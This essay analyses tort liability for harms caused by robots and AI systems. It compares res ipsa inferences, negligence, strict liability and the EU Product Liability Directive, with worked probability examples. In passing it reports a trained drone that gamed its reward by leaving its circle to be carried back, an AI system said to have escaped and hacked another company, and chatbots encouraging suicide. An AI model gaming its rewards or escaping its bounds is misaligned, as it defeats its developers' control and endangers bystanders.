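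Casey expects manufacturers to keep careful records because most recordings will clear them, and he is probably right. But a company that keeps everything can still be slow to hand over the recordings that don't clear it, and the victim may not know what to ask for.

### When is an error evidence of negligence?

Even a complete and accurate log may show only that the system made a mistake. As with the falling barrels, whether the mistake suggests negligence depends partly on how common negligence is. Suppose a share *p* of systems are negligently built, and these fail *r* times as often as the others. The probability that a failed system was negligently built is then *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

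If 10% of systems are negligently built and they fail ten times as often as the rest, the probability that a failed system was negligently built is 1/1.9, or about 53%, which is just enough for a plaintiff to win. If they fail five times as often, the probability is 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, and she loses. These probabilities are the same whether the systems overall fail once in a thousand uses or once in a billion, so an accident's rarity is not in itself evidence of negligence.

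The plaintiff must also prove that negligence caused the failure. If one in ten systems is negligently built, and those systems fail ten times as often as careful ones, the probability that a system that failed was negligently built is 1/1.9, or about 53%. But about a tenth of the negligent systems' failures would have happened even if their developers had taken care, so the probability that negligence caused this particular failure is only 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. She can therefore show that the developer was probably careless and still lose, because she hasn't shown that the carelessness probably caused the failure.

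Good records can give a plaintiff the evidence she needs. Suppose one system in ten is negligently built, and those systems fail five times as often as the others. When a system fails, the odds that it was negligently built are then 5 to 9, or about 36%. Now suppose the log shows that the robot hit someone in plain view in daylight, and that such accidents make up three times as large a share of failures among negligently built systems as among the others. The odds rise to 15 to 9, or about 63%, though she would still need to show that the negligence caused the accident. This is the best argument for Casey's use of records, because the details of an accident can be much stronger evidence of negligence than the bare fact that it happened.

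Inferring fault from an accident requires a rough estimate of how often carelessness causes such accidents. For driving, jurors can draw on their own experience and more than a century of crashes. Casey cites estimates that human error causes as many as 94% of vehicle accidents. For a new AI system, nobody knows what share of developers are careless, partly because there is little agreement on what careful development requires. An update can also change the failure rate overnight. And because copies of the same software share the same flaws, a thousand similar failures may be evidence of only one developer's choices.

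The court decisions Casey cites mostly involve more familiar machines. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), for example, a California appeals court applied res ipsa to an airliner's autopilot. For some of his other examples, Casey cites no decision. His source for an industrial robot that killed a worker is the plaintiff's brief. For a train collision he cites a newspaper story, and he acknowledges that nobody specifically invoked the doctrine. The appeals court in *Coates* refused to allow the inference even for an airbag's control module.

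Medicine has its own obvious cases, such as a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, but a diagnostic program that misses a tumour is a less obvious one. If the program catches 95% of tumours, it will miss 50 out of every 1,000, and a hospital may reasonably use it anyway because its doctors would miss more. Each of those 50 patients may be seriously harmed by a kind of error the hospital expected. A doctor who reviewed the scan may have missed the tumour too, which leaves the patient with two possible defendants who can blame each other.

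Medical records have an advantage over crash logs because investigators can repeat the test. If the hospital kept the scan and the developer kept the version of the program that read it, experts can run the program on the scan again and compare the result with those of rival programs and a panel of radiologists. If the other programs and the radiologists all find the tumour easily, the miss looks much more suspicious, and nobody has to explain how the neural network works. The patient would still have to show that reasonable testing would have revealed the weakness before release.

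In a 2024 article on medical AI, Benjamin Bartlett finds res ipsa promising but too dependent on judges' discretion. The arithmetic supports his concern, because a judge who guesses that careless developers' programs fail twenty times as often as careful developers' programs would send the patient's case to a jury, while one who guesses five times would dismiss it. Neither judge would have data to support the guess.

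## Should the law infer fault, presume it or stop requiring it?

If the law stopped requiring fault, the company behind a robot would pay for the harm it caused whether or not anybody had been careless. A judge would then not have to guess how often careful developers' programs fail. Casey explored this possibility with Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, in *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019), published the same year as his own article. They ask what courts should award or order once a robot has hurt somebody, and they are much more open to dropping fault than Casey is when he writes alone.

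### Six kinds of harm

Their opening example is a self-flying drone. Engineers were training it to stay inside a circle and fly towards the centre by rewarding successful flights. It improved for a while, but then it began turning away whenever it neared the edge, and left the circle. The engineers eventually traced this to their tests. Whenever the drone had strayed outside, they had switched it off, and somebody had carried it back in to start again. Its algorithm had learned that, when the drone was far enough from the centre, leaving the circle was the best way to get there.

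Suppose the drone had hit a bystander on its way out. Its log would show it turning the wrong way, which might persuade a jury that something was wrong with the drone, but not that anybody had been careless. The mistake was in how the engineers reset their tests. Fixing that would have cost little, but Hand's formula also requires an estimate of the risk beforehand, and nobody had thought of this risk.

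Lemley and Casey use the drone to illustrate unforeseen harm, one of six kinds of harm they expect robots to cause. The right-hand column below adds what a court would have to decide about each kind under a fault-based rule.

| Kind of harm | Example | Question for the court |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | Someone appears in front of a self-driving car too late for it to stop | Did any worthwhile precaution exist? |
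| Deliberate least-cost | A car gives cyclists more room and so passes closer to the cars on its other side | Did the designers weigh the risks reasonably? |
| Defect-driven | A factory robot allegedly left its section and crushed a technician's head | Would a reasonable precaution have prevented it? |
| Misuse | Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist remarks within hours | Should the maker have expected this and guarded against it? |
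| Unforeseen | The drone learns to leave its circle | Would reasonable testing have revealed the behaviour? |
| Systemic | Insurers' algorithms often charge perfect drivers with bad credit more than terrible drivers with good credit | Did anyone wrong this particular customer? |

Inferring fault from an accident helps with defects and some unforeseen harms. It helps little with systemic harms. When an insurer overcharges a driver, for example, there is no accident from which to infer fault, and she may never learn that other people pay less.

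Another of their examples poses a problem for Casey's view that investigators don't need to examine the software's inner workings. In the 1990s, researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where more aggressive treatment raised their survival rate. The researchers caught the error because the model was simple enough for them to see how it made its predictions. To catch it in an opaque model, somebody would have had to think of testing the model on asthma patients.

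### Who should pay?

A robot has no money, so Lemley and Casey start with the company that built or owns it. But one company may design the robot, another may collect its training data, a customer may put it to work and somebody else may modify it. Lemley and Casey expect them all to blame each other. They warn that, although courts have long sorted out such disputes between suppliers, "we may really never know who is to blame" if the system keeps learning.

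Lemley and Casey also write that when designers and operators share responsibility for a robot, it has "already proven extremely difficult" to allocate responsibility for accidents. In his own article, Casey reports that the authorities successfully allocated blame and compensation in all 86 of the California crashes he counts as closed-loop. These claims conflict only partly, because the difficulty concerns shared control, and Casey thinks the robot alone was in control in his 86 crashes. But those were test cars with safety drivers, as was the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, which is Lemley and Casey's example of the difficulty. They ask whether the blame belongs to the backup driver or to Uber for relying on one. Twenty pages later, they cite the same crash as one where allocation may be easy, because Uber arguably filled all the roles itself. Both views can be right, because deciding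 that Uber should pay the family, which is mostly what the family needs, is easier than deciding how far its driver was to blame.

Their position on fault is less clear. In the introduction they suggest relying more on no-fault systems, "or at least ones that define fault differently". Later they want the law to stop judging moral guilt and make companies bear the costs that their robots impose on others. Yet they also defend "the idealized cost-internalization vision of negligence reflected in Judge Learned Hand's formula".

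These statements are consistent if the fault to be dropped is moral blame, which makes little sense for a machine. Hand's formula compares costs and requires no guilty mind, but it is still a test of fault, and it does not make a company bear all the costs of its robots. Take the robot maker that reasonably skipped a $50,000 test because the test would only have cut the chance of a $10 million loss from 1% to 0.6%. Under negligence, the maker pays nothing if the loss happens. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $100,000 in damages if it skips the test, or $60,000 in damages plus $50,000 for the test if it runs it. It skips the test under either rule, so the only difference is whether the maker or the victim bears the loss.

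Anyone who wants companies to bear the full cost of their robots should therefore prefer strict liability. Lemley and Casey come close to it, since their position is roughly strict liability for the robot and negligence for the human. They call it "straightforward" to make self-driving cars responsible for the harm they cause, negligent or not, but add that courts must still compare the cars' behaviour with that of the humans involved, so that careless people pay for their own carelessness.

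Blame also makes people more careful. Lemley and Casey doubt that this works on robots, which respond to a penalty only if somebody has built it into their calculations. A programmer can forbid a car to cross a red light, but that might leave it in the path of an oncoming truck, so programmers will usually have to give each harm a numerical weight instead. That creates a problem for any rule based on fault, because a company that records a careful calculation may look worse in court than one that never made it. Under Hand's formula, companies ought to weigh injuries against the cost of preventing them, but internal memos in which companies did so have horrified jurors.

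### Paying without fault, or protecting safe fleets

Abraham and Rabin want manufacturers to pay for crashes involving automated vehicles without a finding of fault. This would avoid the software disputes they fear, and Casey reports that they also think manufacturers are better placed to bear the losses. According to Lemley and Casey, Abraham and Rabin would introduce the scheme only once automated vehicles had a large enough share of the market.

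Casey's main reply is that a stricter rule would make manufacturers pay for crashes caused by careless human drivers. In 2018 a driver in Arizona ran a red light, swerved across three lanes and hit a self-driving van run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. He argues that the van's manufacturer would have to pay for such a crash, and that enough of them would raise the price of a possibly safer service while careless drivers passed their costs on to others. He also thinks manufacturers might spend less on safety, because they would have to pay for hazards other people created however much they spent.

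The point about safety spending is weak, because a company that pays for every crash saves money on every crash it prevents. It has no reason to spend money on crashes it can't prevent, but neither does a company liable only for negligence. The point about careless drivers is better, though a defence based on the victim's own fault would largely answer it. It also matters less under Abraham and Rabin's timetable, because Casey's evidence comes from roads where nearly every other driver was human, and Abraham and Rabin would wait until that had changed.

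Casey also makes the more practical objection that their scheme covers only cars and would need new legislation, while his rule uses existing law and could also apply to drones, ships and delivery robots.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would protect manufacturers instead. If driving data from whole fleets showed that an automated vehicle was at least twice as safe as conventional ones, its maker would no longer be liable for defective design. This would settle in advance how much safety the law requires. Casey likes using performance data instead of searching through the code, but he calls blanket protection "fatally flawed". He asks how anyone would measure safety, why the threshold should be two instead of three or 300, and why human drivers should set the standard once something better exists. Horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916 had nearly seven times the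 death rate of the city's cars in 1997, so a similar rule would have given carmakers immunity long ago. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Casey doesn't want manufacturers to reduce their safety efforts once they have cut that number to 20,000.

Lemley and Casey propose much the same idea. To encourage improvement, they suggest a "safe harbor" for self-driving cars that are significantly safer than average, or than human drivers. Alternatively, the law could hold robots liable for performing worse than their peers, or even shut down the worst 10% in each category every year. Comparing robots with each other avoids the objection about human drivers, but yearly shutdowns would eventually remove excellent robots that were only slightly worse than the rest. A good average also doesn't help the person a car hits. A fleet can be twice as safe as human drivers and still include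 a car that veers onto the pavement because an engineer ignored a warning.

### How strict is "strict" products liability?

Some scholars think products liability already solves the problem. Ryan Calo, for example, wrote that people injured by products they buy can generally rely on strict liability and "do not need to show negligence". Casey calls this view a zombie because it persists even though scholars keep refuting it. He argues that in most states, liability depends on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the risk and reasonably reduced it, which is in effect a negligence test. He makes an exception for manufacturing defects, for which liability is strict.

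That exception rarely helps the victim of a software error. Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a manufacturing defect is generally a flaw in how a company made a particular item, not one in the whole product line. A bug in every copy of a program is therefore a design problem. He thinks one test for design defects, based on the safety consumers expect, arguably imposes strict liability as well. But plaintiffs who win under it could very often have won with an inference like res ipsa.

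Ramakrishnan also points out that products liability covers only products that somebody sells or distributes. It would not cover a company that harms outsiders with an AI system it keeps for its own use, and he reports that one such system has already escaped and hacked into another company. It might also not cover a firm that builds and runs its own robotaxis. Negligence does not require that anyone sold or distributed a product.

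### Is the inference strict liability in practice?

Casey writes that in the California crashes, when the evidence did not point to human negligence, "the presumption of fault shifted to the robot". That sounds a lot like strict liability with a defence for the victim's own fault. Whether it amounts to that depends on what the manufacturer can use to rebut the presumption, particularly whether careful testing counts. The table shows who would bear the loss when a robot car hits a pedestrian.

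| Cause of the accident | Inference, with careful testing as a defence | Inference, without that defence | Strict liability, with a victim-fault defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian's carelessness | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| A driving error that careful testing would have caught | Company | Company | Company |
| A driving error that careful testing would have missed | Pedestrian | Company | Company |
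| A small child ran out too late for any car to stop | Pedestrian | Pedestrian, if the company shows that the car drove well | Company |

Casey quotes with approval the "commonsense notion" that liability should attach only when harm is reasonably preventable, so he probably means careful testing to be a defence. If so, his rule differs from strict liability in the last two rows. The difference may shrink in practice. A jury that has seen video of a car driving into somebody for no visible reason may not care how many miles the company simulated, and a company that expects this will settle. But a jury that is only permitted to infer fault can decline to, whereas under strict liability the victim would not need the inference.

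### The same argument about newer AI

Ramakrishnan writes about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. He defends the negligence standard, but with an inference much like Casey's. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, he thinks the claim should reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A judge might even require the developer to prove that it took care. He reasons that such behaviour strongly suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

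The problem of the falling barrels also applies to chatbots. A chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people may give a few of them terrible advice even if its developer was very careful. One terrible reply is therefore weaker evidence of fault than weeks of harmful encouragement to the same user.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, prefers strict liability. He argues that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because courts look for precautions the defendant failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 English case that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's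 dangerous behaviour was unpredictable. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

One of his arguments for negligence concerns disasters too big for a developer to pay for. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, or release it more profitably with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the company took care by choosing the safer release, and the company would then survive. This argument only works if the company believes a jury would excuse a trillion-dollar disaster.

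Weil's point about causation is harder to answer. When a model is opaque, a plaintiff will struggle to show that a test the developer skipped would have prevented her injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often demand less proof of causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

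This might help the plaintiff who could show a 53% chance that the developer was careless but only a 47% chance that carelessness caused the failure. But Ramakrishnan describes courts as lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong, and this plaintiff's evidence is barely sufficient. If she also relies on the accident to show negligence, she is asking the jury to infer both negligence and causation from the same event.

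### What the EU has legislated

The EU has written presumptions into its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must update their national laws by that date. Software counts as a product. Putting a product into service includes a company's own first commercial use of it, so the directive should cover robotaxis that their maker never sells. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

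Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so raw lidar data might not be enough. Defendants can seek evidence from claimants too.

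Under article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under article 9.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

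The court must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

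These rules would have helped some of the American plaintiffs. The court in *Coates* refused the inference because the plaintiff could in theory have proved a specific defect, whereas a European court would ask whether proving it was excessively difficult. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it could not find the crash data. Under the European rules, a company in that position would risk a presumption that its car was defective, although it would have to disclose only the evidence at its disposal.

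The result is close to the third column of the table above. Careful testing is not a defence in itself, so the company pays for an error that its tests missed. It can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove that defence under certain conditions. It does not pay for the child whom no car could have avoided, because the car was not defective. Courts can also reduce the award if the claimant was partly at fault. But judges will still have to guess at some failure rates, because a claimant who relies on the presumption for complex cases must show that a defect is "likely", and the directive sets no numerical threshold.

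The directive does not help a patient who wants to sue a hospital for relying carelessly on a diagnostic program. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Under that proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. If the patient had established the hospital's fault and shown that the program's output led to her injury, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the output, provided this was reasonably likely. The plaintiff with the 47% chance could not prove that link. Without the proposal, a European patient in that plaintiff's position must rely on her own country's law.
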